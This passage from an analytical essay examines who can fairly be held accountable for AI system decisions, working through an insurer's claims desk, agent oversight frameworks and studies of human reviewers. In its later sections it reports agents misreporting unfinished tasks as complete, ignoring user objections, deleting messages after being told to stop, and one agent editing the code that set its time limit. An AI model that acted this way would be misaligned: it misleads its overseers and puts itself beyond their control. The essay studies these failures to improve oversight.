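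But the change creates another difficulty. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hoped that identifying whose reasons a system tracks would help show who controls it. According to some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, every good reason is a reason for everybody. On these theories, if a fact gives the operator a reason to stop the car, it gives the designer the same reason, so the reasons the car tracks cannot show that the operator controls it. Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. The first two are to reject those moral theories, or to return to motivating reasons and justify the tracking condition some other way. Veluwenkamp prefers the third, which is to let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible and to use the tracking condition only to judge whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts.

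The distinction between tracking and tracing is useful for role charts. Tracking concerns whether the claims system responds to what matters in a claim, while tracing concerns whether the head of claims understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. An organisation that assesses the two separately will not treat a good model as evidence that it chose the right manager.

Kozlovski doubts that systems should track only good reasons. A gambling addict tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he intends to gamble away his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, but it would be odd for the car to refuse. Designers could prevent such refusals by limiting the reasons a system responds to, so that the car avoids lawns and pedestrians but does not evaluate destinations.

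Kozlovski's main objection applies even then. Good reasons often fail to settle a choice because the options differ in kind and can't be measured in a common unit. An AI system might recommend giving an organ to one patient when the reasons for giving it to another are neither weaker, stronger nor exactly equal. No position on the scale of near and distant reasons would resolve this. If the system explains that it chose the first patient because of her age, the doctor still cannot justify the choice, since other facts favoured the second. To answer for the choice, the doctor would need to know what trade-offs the designers had built in. Designing the system to offer both options and leave the choice to the doctor would be more honest, although Kozlovski notes that such a system might be of little use if these cases are common.

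### Vagueness and attempts to keep score

Kozlovski also raises the most common complaint about the tracing condition, that nobody knows how much a person must understand. Knowing how the system usually behaves might be enough, or the person might need expert knowledge of its internal workings. Kozlovski replies that the framework is deliberately vague on this point so that people can adapt it to different uses.

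That reply works only if somebody adapts the standard in advance. Otherwise, after an accident, an investigator can choose a strict standard or the company a lax one. For the head of claims, a reasonable standard would include knowing how often the model is wrong on each type of claim, the conditions in which it tends to fail, and what a wrong refusal does to a family. They would not need to know how the model's calculations work, just as a hospital director does not need to know how a scanner works.

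Engineers have complained for years that they cannot use the concept of meaningful human control to build systems. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews attempts to make it usable. For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed rules of the form "if the mission, place and method are of this kind, then a human must do that". For automated driving, Calvert and colleagues proposed a "cascade model", which identifies the people who could influence a vehicle and scores how far each can exert meaningful control over it. Calvert found no comparable framework in healthcare, where a clinician still clearly controls the support systems.

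A score could make control easier to compare across systems, but it matters how the marks are combined. Suppose an assessor marks understanding and acceptance of responsibility out of ten, and gives the programmers in the split case 9 for understanding and 1 for acceptance, and the commanders the reverse. If the assessor averages the marks, both groups get 5, the same as a person who is moderately good at both. If the assessor takes the lower mark, both get 1, which is much closer to the truth. Adding up the best marks in the organisation would be worse than averaging, because it would give the army 18 out of 20 even though neither group scores well on both.

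### Control before and after an AI agent acts

The tracking and tracing conditions are harder to meet when a system takes a long series of actions instead of making single recommendations. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (September 2026) imagine the leader of a research group who has an AI agent handle her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If she approves each action, she might as well do the work herself. If she only checks overall patterns from time to time, she will notice harm after it has happened.

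Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as the slot being taken. But students tend to ask for meetings at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on them. The group leader might have approved each refusal, but she cares a great deal about supervising her students and would be dismayed by the overall result. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's terms, the agent has tracked her near reasons and missed a distant one.

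Baum and colleagues therefore want her to exercise control mainly before and after the agent acts, which they call anticipatory oversight. They borrow from the management writer Peter Drucker the idea that a manager who delegates should set the goals and limits beforehand and assess the results afterwards. A human assistant would also pick up unstated priorities from colleagues and conversation. An AI agent may not, so the group leader has to write hers down. The resulting document, which Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, has four kinds of content:

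- Purposes, such as keeping up with correspondence, and which of them come first in a conflict.
- Boundaries on what the agent may do, such as never sending out unpublished manuscripts.
- Considerations for cases the rules do not settle, such as the importance of supervising students.
- Triggers for handing a matter back to her, such as a second refusal to the same student.

The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards she compares the record of its actions with what she wrote, and revises the agenda where it was wrong or incomplete. She may discover priorities she did not know she had, as she does when she sees who has lost out on meetings. People affected by the agent's actions, such as the students, should also be able to object. For this to work, the agenda must be able to express reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules, whoever reviews the records must be able to understand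 them, and her revisions must reach the agent promptly.

This also answers Veluwenkamp's worry about whose reasons a system tracks. Baum and colleagues argue that the reasons in the agenda belong to the group leader because of her roles. She has a duty to these students as their supervisor, even if everyone has some reason to want students to do well. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this answer works only where someone has such a role.

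Baum and colleagues describe four ways the arrangement can fail. The "principal" is the person the agent works for, and the "provider" is the company that supplies it.

| Failure | What happens | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda leaves out something the principal's role required | The principal |
| Translation | The system cannot turn the agenda into a form the agent can follow | The provider |
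| Compliance | The agent departs from the agenda while it works | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the records with the agenda | The principal, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

Baum and colleagues hold that if the agenda was reasonable, none of these failures occurred, and harm followed anyway, the principal owes an explanation despite not being at fault. This is Kiener's idea of strict answerability. The principal and the provider may also both have to answer in full for the same harm, since one person's responsibility does not reduce another's.

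The table is more useful than an A alone because it links each kind of failure to someone who could have prevented it. The division is less clear in practice, since a principal who keeps using an agent after seeing it ignore the agenda can hardly leave all the responsibility to the provider.

The paper also considers the worry that this could become oversight theatre. A company could write an agenda, schedule inspections and file the reports, so that somebody appeared to be in control, without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues admit that their framework cannot prevent this, but they think it makes the pretence easier to detect. One sign would be an agenda that has not changed after a year of inspections, because it is more likely that nobody has been reading the records than that the agenda was perfect.

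Inspection also requires accurate records. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Shapira and colleagues tried to make working AI agents misbehave, and found that some reported a task as complete when the state of the computer showed that it was not. A principal who inspects only the agent's own reports would miss such a failure. Baum and colleagues suspect that current agents do not meet their requirements. They say that where a high-risk use needs anticipatory oversight and the requirements cannot be met, the organisation should postpone using the agent rather than lower the standard.

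Their account covers one person supervising one or more agents. It leaves aside cases in which several people share the oversight or the principal is an institution, as in most companies. If the head of claims writes the agenda, the model-risk manager reads the records and the vendor changes the model, understanding and responsibility can again fall to different people, as they did with the programmers and the commanders.

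## Putting the conditions to each row of a role chart

An organisation can check in advance whether understanding and responsibility have fallen to different people. For each row of its role chart, it should ask whether it would be fair to blame the person marked A (accountable). Researchers who study human oversight, the job of monitoring an AI system and stepping in when it goes wrong, have proposed tests that make this question easier to answer.

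### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer can do this only by meeting four requirements:

- Causal power: the person can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world.
- Epistemic access: the person has sufficient knowledge of their decision situation.
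- Self-control: the person can decide on any course of action open to them and, having decided, carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the person has intentions that suit the role.

How much causal power an overseer needs depends on the system. Someone who supervises a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who oversees a system that assesses university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the supplier. Epistemic access includes knowing what could go wrong and which action would prevent it, but doesn't require knowing everything about the system. People lack self-control if they are drunk, have not slept, or do work so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. A racist who oversees the admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly has causal power, epistemic access and self-control,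 but lacks fitting intentions.

Sterz and colleagues claim that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. On this view, an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions, and a racist overseer who meets the three conditions but lacks such intentions is responsible but ineffective. If they are right, an employer who gives reviewers too little time to understand the files gets poor oversight and cannot fairly blame the reviewers for it.

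The claim has to allow for blame tracing, since a reviewer who arrives drunk lacks self-control but is still to blame for the errors he misses. Sterz and colleagues say they mean guidance control by self-control, but their definition seems stricter, because Frankfurt's Jones had guidance control even though he could not have carried out any other decision. The stricter definition is better for oversight, since an overseer who can only go along with the system cannot prevent its errors.

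Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that a 2025 seminar of specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law adopted the same four requirements. Several of Sterz's co-authors took part, which weakens the seminar's support for those requirements. The seminar's group on hiring drew a distinction that is more useful for a role chart, between risks to one applicant and risks that appear only in the aggregate, such as discrimination over several years.

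*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses that distinction to divide oversight into layers. Real-time overseers correct single outputs. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many outputs and can have the system retrained or the work reorganised. Compliance overseers enforce regulations and contracts. In the paper's hospital example, a radiologist overrides one wrong scan reading, while the clinical lead suspends the tool for the medical conditions it gets wrong. At the insurer, the reviewers are real-time overseers and the head of claims ought to be a systemic one, so they need different powers and information.

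Gaube and colleagues also divide monitoring into having the right information, noticing it, and interpreting it correctly. Suppose the model refuses every claim for a burst pipe. If those are one claim in twenty, as in the earlier example, there are 60 a day, and each reviewer sees about 15 of them scattered among 300 files. A reviewer could easily miss that the model refused all 15, although the desk's totals by type of claim would make the fault obvious.

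### Authority and the capacity to check

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, propose a simpler test. They write about software companies where AI agents produce code, automated checks run on it, and a human reviewer approves it before it goes live. A person has authority over a decision if they have the formal right to make it and the organisation recognises them as the one who made it, whether or not they understand it. A person has capacity if, in the time available, they can work out what went into the decision, how it came about and how it might be wrong, well enough to warrant responsibility for it. Expertise alone is not enough for capacity, because an expert also needs time, attention and access to the original material.

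The same person must meet both conditions. If a decision goes ahead and nobody meets both, Romanchuk and Bondar call the result a responsibility vacuum. The tracing condition is similar but requires somebody to understand the system, whereas Romanchuk and Bondar require somebody to understand the particular decision.

Romanchuk and Bondar explain how a vacuum arises by comparing two rates. G is the number of decisions needing approval that a system produces in a given time. H, a person's verification capacity, is the number that person can verify with real understanding in the same time. While G is no greater than H, the reviewer can study every decision. When G exceeds H by a large enough factor, the time for each decision falls below the minimum needed to understand it. Reviewers then keep approving, but they rely on signs such as a green tick from the testing software, which Romanchuk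 and Bondar call ritual review. An approval looks the same in the records whether the reviewer studied the decision for an hour or glanced at it.

Companies usually respond to a bad approval by adding automated checks, which Romanchuk and Bondar think can make matters worse. The insurer might add five, to confirm that the policy is in force, the address matches, the sum is within the limit, the photographs are attached and the claimant has no history of fraud. The reviewer would then see five green ticks beside a refusal. None of them shows whether the pipe burst or leaked slowly, but they are much quicker to read than the plumber's report, so a reviewer in a hurry reads them instead. After a year of this, reviewers may seldom open the report, and H falls although nobody has left the team. The worst kind of check relies on the system's own statement that it has done something. Romanchuk and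 Bondar give the example of software that looks for the words "tests: pass" in an agent's output and treats them as proof that the tests ran.

Automated checks can still help if they save the reviewer some work. If a reliable check of the policy's dates and limits cut the time for a full review from ten minutes to five, H would double. A check can also pick out the files most likely to be wrong. Sterz and colleagues suggest this for hiring, where a tool might set aside the applicants whom the system has obviously assessed fairly. Naito (2026) objects in *Flow-by-Flow* that such a tool can be wrong too, so somebody has to verify it. The insurer can do that by having people check some of the files the tool passed.

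Romanchuk and Bondar use schematic examples and say that the vacuum follows from their assumptions and needs no empirical validation. This is reasonable for the arithmetic, since a person who can verify 40 decisions a day cannot verify 300. But their claim that reviewers look at the original material less when they have more checks to read is about how people behave, so it needs evidence. They cite general research on reliance on automation but measure nothing themselves, and they have no evidence that review collapses at a threshold instead of getting steadily worse. Naito cites some evidence from patent offices that would fit either pattern. After promotions that cut the hours allowed for each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less likely to be valid.

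They also assume that decisions can outgrow any number of reviewers. This is plausible for software agents, because a company can run thousands of them in parallel, but the number of home claims is limited by how many policies the insurer has sold and how many pipes burst. Naito's argument concerns patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit as much as they like, and he accepts that hiring may keep pace where an institution controls its caseload. So if G exceeds H at the insurer, the gap results from someone's decision there about how many reviewers to employ.

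### One day at the claims desk

An eight-hour day leaves each reviewer about seven hours for files after breaks and meetings. With 300 files, that is 84 seconds per file. Suppose a real check, in which the reviewer reads the plumber's report, looks at the photographs and compares both with the policy, takes ten minutes. Each reviewer can then check 42 files a day, and the team of four can check 168. G is 1,200 and H is 168, so the system produces about seven times as many decisions as the team can verify.

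Suppose too that the system is more accurate than in the earlier example and makes the wrong recommendation on 5% of claims, or 60 a day, and that a real check catches 70% of errors. If the reviewers check 168 files at random and confirm the rest without reading them, they will see eight or nine errors and catch about six. The other 54 or so will go out to policyholders.

The insurer could hire more people. Checking all 1,200 files takes 12,000 minutes, a full day's work for 29 reviewers. They would catch 42 errors and miss 18, because even a real check misses three in ten. The insurer could also keep four reviewers and use a screening tool to choose their files. If the 168 files it chose contained half of the day's errors, the reviewers would catch 21.

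| Arrangement | Reviewers | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 168 files at random | 4 | 6 | 54 |
| Check 168 files chosen by a good screening tool | 4 | 21 | 39 |
| Check every file | 29 | 42 | 18 |

These figures are invented, but any insurer could measure its own by timing careful checks and planting errors. The conclusion does not depend much on the exact figures. If a real check took five minutes instead of ten, the four reviewers, checking at random, would catch 12 errors a day and miss 48.

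Growth makes the situation worse, and managers may not notice. Naito points out that an institution learns only of the errors it detects. If the insurer doubles its business to 2,400 claims a day without hiring anyone, the system makes 120 errors a day. The reviewers still check 168 files and catch about six errors, so a manager who tracks the number caught sees no change, while the number missed rises from 54 to 114.

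### What the head of claims can find out

Random checks catch very few errors but are a good way to measure how many there are. If the reviewers check 168 random files a day for five days, they find about 29 errors in 840 files, or 3.5%. This is the rate of detectable errors, which is 70% of the true 5% rate. The standard error of a proportion *p* in a random sample of *n* files is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.035 × 0.965/840), or about 0.63 percentage points. About 95% of such samples give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the actual one, so the head of claims can estimate the rate of detectable errors to within about 1.2 points.

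To estimate the true error rate from this, the head of claims needs to know what share of errors a real check catches, which can be measured with planted errors. Dividing by that share, 0.7, gives an estimate of 5%, with a range of roughly 3% to 7%. The sample has to be random. If reviewers pick files that look odd, they will catch more errors, but they can't use those files to estimate how many errors the others contain. An insurer that uses a screening tool should therefore still reserve some checks for randomly chosen files.

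By the end of the week, the head of claims can know that about one recommendation in twenty is wrong. On an ordinary day 1,032 files go out without a real check, so about 52 are wrong. If the errors are scattered, the head cannot know which 52. They can explain why the company accepts that error rate, and why it employs four reviewers rather than 29. But they are not to blame for failing to reverse this family's refusal, since they had no way to identify it.

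The case is different if the errors are concentrated in one type of claim. At 60 burst-pipe claims a day, a system that got all of them wrong and everything else right would have an error rate of exactly 5%. The five-day audit would include about 42 burst-pipe claims, and all 29 errors it found would be among them. A head of claims who read the audit report would know that any refusal for a burst pipe was probably wrong. They could send all such claims to the reviewers, who would need ten of their combined 28 hours a day to check them. At the same 70% detection rate, the reviewers would catch 42 errors a day, the same number as 29 reviewers would by checking every file. A head who read the report and did nothing would be answerable, and very likely to blame, for each family refused afterwards.

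The family already knows that its pipe burst, so an appeal to somebody who has ten minutes to read the file can find an error that the audit missed. But appeals help only the people who make them, and nobody appeals against a payment that is too generous.

### Testing the people on the row

The reviewer who confirmed the family's refusal has authority over it but not the capacity to verify it. If the Overrule button works, they have causal power over the file, but 84 seconds give them epistemic access only to a glaring error, such as a refusal that names the wrong house. By the 290th file, they may not have much self-control either. They can fairly be held accountable for the 42 files they had time to check, for glaring errors in the rest, and for not telling anyone that they were confirming files unread. Although they could stop after 42 files and leave the other 258 in the queue, they would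 probably not keep the job for long, and that is a lot to expect of the most junior person on the chart.

The head of claims is marked A (accountable) for 1,200 decisions a day and cannot verify any of them. They can control the overall arrangement if they have the power to suspend the system and to change staffing or quotas. Once there has been an audit, they can also know enough about it. Baum and colleagues draw on the human-factors researcher Thomas Sheridan's list of five functions of a person supervising an automated process: planning the work, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. The head of claims can answer mainly for the planning and the learning. If there has been no audit, they lack the knowledge, but they may be to blame for that because they had the power to order one.

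The model-risk manager is in the opposite position, able to test the model but, with only a C, unable to make anyone act on the results. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for large banks, describes the role more fully as "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and the standing and influence to get changes made. An insurer's model-risk manager with a C may have the expertise and independence but not the standing and influence. If so, they can fairly answer for the quality of the tests and for giving a clear warning, but not for what the head of claims does with it. The guidance is not enforceable and leaves out generative AI, so even at a bank it would not cover a claims system built on a language model. Still, the three qualities are worth looking for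 in anyone whose job is to find a model's errors.

The vendor has no letter, but it has a good deal of control and knowledge. Its engineers decide when to replace the model and are the first to learn of many of its faults, but they don't know what the insurer's policies cover or how many reviewers there are. The Federal Reserve expects banks to test a bought model and monitor its results even though the vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. Similarly, AAE (2025), the association of European actuaries, says in its comments on the August 2025 Opinion on AI from EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance supervisor, that insurers remain responsible for AI systems they buy from outside. The insurer therefore cannot send the family to the vendor. But the insurer can fairly hold the vendor accountable for faults the vendor knew about and concealed, and for changing the model without notice.

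On Sterz and colleagues' account, more than one of these people can be responsible for the same refusals, for example if the vendor warned the head of claims about burst pipes and then shipped the faulty model anyway.

### Rewriting the chart

The original row covered one task, paying or refusing a home claim. The insurer does this 1,200 times a day, and nobody there both controls and understands all of those decisions. Romanchuk and Bondar see three options for a company in this position. It can slow the system down until people can verify what it produces, which for four reviewers means 168 claims a day. It can make somebody responsible for batches of decisions, or for the system, instead of for each decision. Or it can give the system formal authority and accept liability for its errors, though they admit this leaves the vacuum in place for individual decisions.

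Making someone responsible for the system suits the insurer best, because the head of claims can know the error rate. This requires splitting the row into tasks that one person can control and understand. The vendor's column now names its release manager, since a company cannot be a named person.

| Task | Reviewer who has the file | Head of claims | Model-risk manager | Vendor's release manager |
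|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide a claim that gets a full check | R, A | I | none | none |
| Choose which claims go out without a full check, and how many reviewers to employ | C | R, A | C | none |
| Report the error rate each week, by type of claim | R | I | A | none |
| Allow a new version of the model to decide claims | none | C | R, A | C |
| Announce every change to the model | none | I | I | R, A |

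Reviewers now confirm only the files they have read, so a recorded confirmation means that somebody checked the claim. The head of claims answers for letting the other files go out, a decision they make perhaps once a month and have time to understand. The model-risk manager can now block a new version instead of only advising against it.

Each row still has only one A, partly by convention and partly because two people who share oversight may each leave the work to the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they tried their framework on a hiring system with two official overseers.

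The new chart does not catch any more errors than the old one. About 54 wrong decisions a day still go out until the head of claims acts, and most of these never had a human reviewer. Some companies will prefer the old chart because they may find this embarrassing to write down. But the old chart was misleading, since it suggested that a person had considered every claim. The new chart also makes it easy to see which A may be assigned to the wrong person. If the finance department sets the number of reviewers, the head of claims fails the test on the second row, and the A for staffing belongs to somebody in finance.

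### Questions for any row

The questions below apply to any row where a person is accountable for what an AI system does. Someone other than the chart's author should ask them and look for evidence as well as an answer.

1. Is the decision on this row a single case, or the arrangement for handling thousands of them?
2. If the person with the A tried to change the decision or stop the system today, would it work, and whose permission would they need? Has anyone tried it on a dummy case?
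3. How many of these decisions arrive in a day, and how many can the person check with real understanding?
4. If the system began to fail on one type of case, what would the person see, and how soon?
5. When somebody planted errors, how many did the person catch at their normal pace?
6. What does it cost the person to say no, in time, pay or standing?
7. If one person has the control and another has the knowledge, who is going to give either of them what they lack, and by when?
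8. If the person fails any of these tests, who made the choice that put them in that position?

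## What studies and cases show about people in these roles

Researchers have begun to test whether people who oversee AI systems have the control and knowledge implied by a role chart. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories and software development, where AI agents write code and ask a person to approve their actions. The best-known case from insurance involves doctors who spent about a second on each claim they refused.

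### The drone experiment

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how much choice people need to feel responsible. Each of 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone flying by itself. Towards the end of each video, a sound warned them of a problem such as strong wind or a low battery. Ten seconds later, six actions appeared, such as flying higher or landing at once, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

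In each of the first nine rounds, one action would save the drone, and the system never removed that action. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from one to seven.

The group with one action felt less responsible than each of the other three groups, which did not differ significantly. Faas and colleagues compared the groups with the Kruskal-Wallis test, whose statistic H is larger when the groups' ratings differ more. With four groups, chance produces an H above 7.8 about one time in twenty. H was 98.87 for felt responsibility, 58.58 for how far participants thought they had caused the crash or could have prevented it, and 18.56 for how far they thought they had understood it or could have foreseen it.

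The one-action group also chose correctly more often (H = 128.88) and faster. This is unsurprising because the only action they could choose was the right one, so they could go wrong only by rejecting it or running out of time. Cutting the options from six to four or two, which still left people a choice of actions, did not significantly improve accuracy.

Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but the last round does not quite support this. None of the six actions in that round would have saved the drone, so participants with six actions had no more control over the crash than participants with one, yet they felt more responsible. They may well have thought that a different action would have worked, because some of the actions looked plausible and their choices had mattered in earlier rounds. If felt responsibility follows apparent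 choice, an insurer cannot show that its reviewers have real control by asking them whether they feel responsible. Reviewers might give the same answer whether or not their Overrule button works.

The experiment has other limits. Nothing real was at stake, the participants were online volunteers who probably knew little about drones, and they rated only themselves, the system and its developer. Some of the paper's figures also disagree. Participants rejected every action 22, 11, 6 and 11 times in the groups with one, two, four and six options, or 50 times in total, but the discussion section gives 44 out of 2,800 decisions. The 2,800 is ten decisions for each of the 280 people recruited, although the analysis leaves out six of them. The abstract reports that participants' views of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference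 (H = 11.35). None of this affects the main finding, and participants rarely rejected every action by either count.

*Give Me a Choice* (2024), an earlier report of the same experiment, adds that the one-action group felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, and that both gaps widened over the ten rounds. An employer who reduces a job to pressing Confirm may make it harder for the worker to keep paying attention, though the experiment was too short to show this.

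### Errors that give no warning

AI systems often make errors without any signal like the sound that alerted the drone's overseers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed an automatic check, and sometimes contained a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem or misread evidence of it.

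Some of the twelve people interviewed before the experiment said they had noticed their own carelessness only when something went wrong. One had stopped checking until an AI system cited an article that did not exist. This matters for the knowledge condition because a reviewer can honestly report having checked a file and felt sure about it, but that report is weak evidence that the check could have found the error.

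Better displays may not make people more accurate at checking an AI's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who read a step-by-step record of its actions missed small errors with large effects. A new display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. A company that measured only speed and staff satisfaction would miss this lack of improvement in accuracy.

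The largest test of whether people stop a dangerous action comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In its manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user for permission before it runs commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and, once in each session, replaced the command shown in a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

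Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and programmers at work may be more careful. Perhaps more usefully, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit would explain the drop, but so might selection, since testers who click without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Either explanation should worry an insurer that gives each reviewer 300 files a day.

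People without a technical background also let through many actions that go beyond what the user asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which overreached in this way. One group approved or refused every action. A second left the decisions to an AI model. A third set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each kind of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

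In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people who decided on every action. Such rules might relieve tired reviewers, and they resemble the normative agenda that Baum, Kiener and colleagues recommend. The group with rules did worse because its 35 members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions, and then approved most of what they were asked about. Of the 245 overreaching actions they faced, 148 went ahead, 133 of them with the user's personal approval.

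Some participants may have liked the extra action, in which case approving it was not a mistake. But careful thought is unlikely, since the group that decided every action spent about 142 seconds on all 18, or roughly eight seconds each.

### How often people approve

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. That rate alone does not show that they are careless, because most of the prompts are probably for safe commands. In the earlier insurer example, if the system is wrong on 5% of claims, perfect reviewers would confirm 95% of its recommendations, while reviewers who catch only six of the day's 60 errors would confirm 99.5%. Someone who saw only the approval rate would need to know the system's error rate very precisely to tell excellent reviewers from nearly useless ones.

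Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, against 3% of individual prompts. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so a person can compare it with what they wanted, while a single command may mean little out of context. Users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds, not because they found a fault in it. But the gap suggests that what an organisation asks people to approve affects whether they think about it. So a head of claims might give more thought to a monthly decision about the whole desk than a reviewer gives to the 200th file.

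Users give mixed accounts of how carefully they review what agents ask to do. In the survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%, not significantly lower than the 67% among the rest. So how carefully a person reviews one part of a job is poor evidence of how carefully they review another.

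Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. For six of the seven types of action, developers whose systems could cause physical harm if they failed also approved without close review more often than others. The sample was not representative, and people who hear about more incidents may work in ways the survey did not measure. Still, an employer should not assume that a training session about AI risks will make people review actions more carefully.

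Many of the developers knew they were falling short. Half admitted that they sometimes accepted code they only partly understood, to save time on rewriting it. 46% worried that they might have to answer for code that they could not fully follow or had stopped thinking of as their own. 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what the agents wrote, which is the problem of verification capacity as developers experience it. Developers who knowingly accepted code they only partly understood cannot plead that they thought they understood it. Whether they have some other excuse depends on what would have happened to them if they had taken the time.

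There is also some evidence that reviewers change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines was 22% lower in the latest tenth of reviews than in the earliest. Approval of human-written code declined in the same projects over roughly the same period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general.

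Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers mostly comment on things they want changed, so better code from the agents would also have led to more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues concede that they did not directly measure the code's quality. They also found that the typical time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this probably reflects time spent in a queue, so it is weak evidence of how long anyone looked at the code.

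People who approve fewer of an AI agent's individual steps may also still oversee it well. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes usage data in which experienced users let the agent run for long periods without approving each step, but interrupted it more often than newer users. They may be focusing on the moments that need their attention, and an employer who counted only approvals would miss this.

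### Refusals in seconds

A clear documented case of sign-off without review concerns Cigna, a large American health insurer. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, published by the news organisation ProPublica, reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it and sent mismatches to a doctor, who could sign the refusals in batches. Cigna defended the process as a way to speed up payment for routine procedures and said the reviews took place after patients had been treated.

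At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At ten minutes each, the time a real check takes in the earlier example, they would take 50,000 hours. The doctors had the formal authority to decide and the training to judge a patient's file, but these gave them no knowledge of what was in it. On Romanchuk and Bondar's test, they had authority without capacity. They are still not blameless, because a doctor who signs a batch of refusals unread knows that nobody has considered them, even though the doctor may not know that a particular refusal is wrong. If the signature is supposed to mean that a doctor has made a judgement, the doctor can fairly be held responsible for giving a false impression, and the managers who designed the process can be held responsible for making that the normal way to work.

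In July 2023, patients brought a class action in a federal court in California against the company, but not against the doctors who had signed. They argued that a doctor should have judged whether their treatment was medically necessary. In March 2025 the court dismissed parts of the case and allowed others to go ahead. At that stage a court considers only whether the allegations, if true, would break the law, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors had worked or that anyone was at fault.

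### Objections that change nothing

The Cigna doctors could presumably have declined to sign, but other people try to control a system and fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses incidents in which agents went wrong. In 42 cases, the agent had relatively little autonomy and an attempt to intervene failed. In 25 of those, the agent received the user's objection but continued or escalated its actions. Because all 42 are failed interventions, they do not show how often an objection works.

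Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. She had no way to enforce her instructions. Limits that look more technical can have the same weakness. Passi and Singh (2026) note in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a research agent built by Sakana AI tried to edit the code that set its time limit when it ran out of time for its experiments.

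Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. They conclude that overseers need to understand the system, see what it is doing, control it and have the chance to intervene in time. They also find that organisations often make users responsible for oversight without giving them the authority or resources to do it, and that a pause button does not help someone who cannot tell when to press it. Testing a role chart on a dummy case should therefore include stopping the system halfway through a task, when it has already started to change things.

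### How much the person adds

Douer and Meyer have tried to measure what a person contributes to a decision made with a machine's help. In Douer and Meyer (2019), *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, they define the person's share for the simplest case, in which the system sorts things into two classes and the person then acts:

Share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

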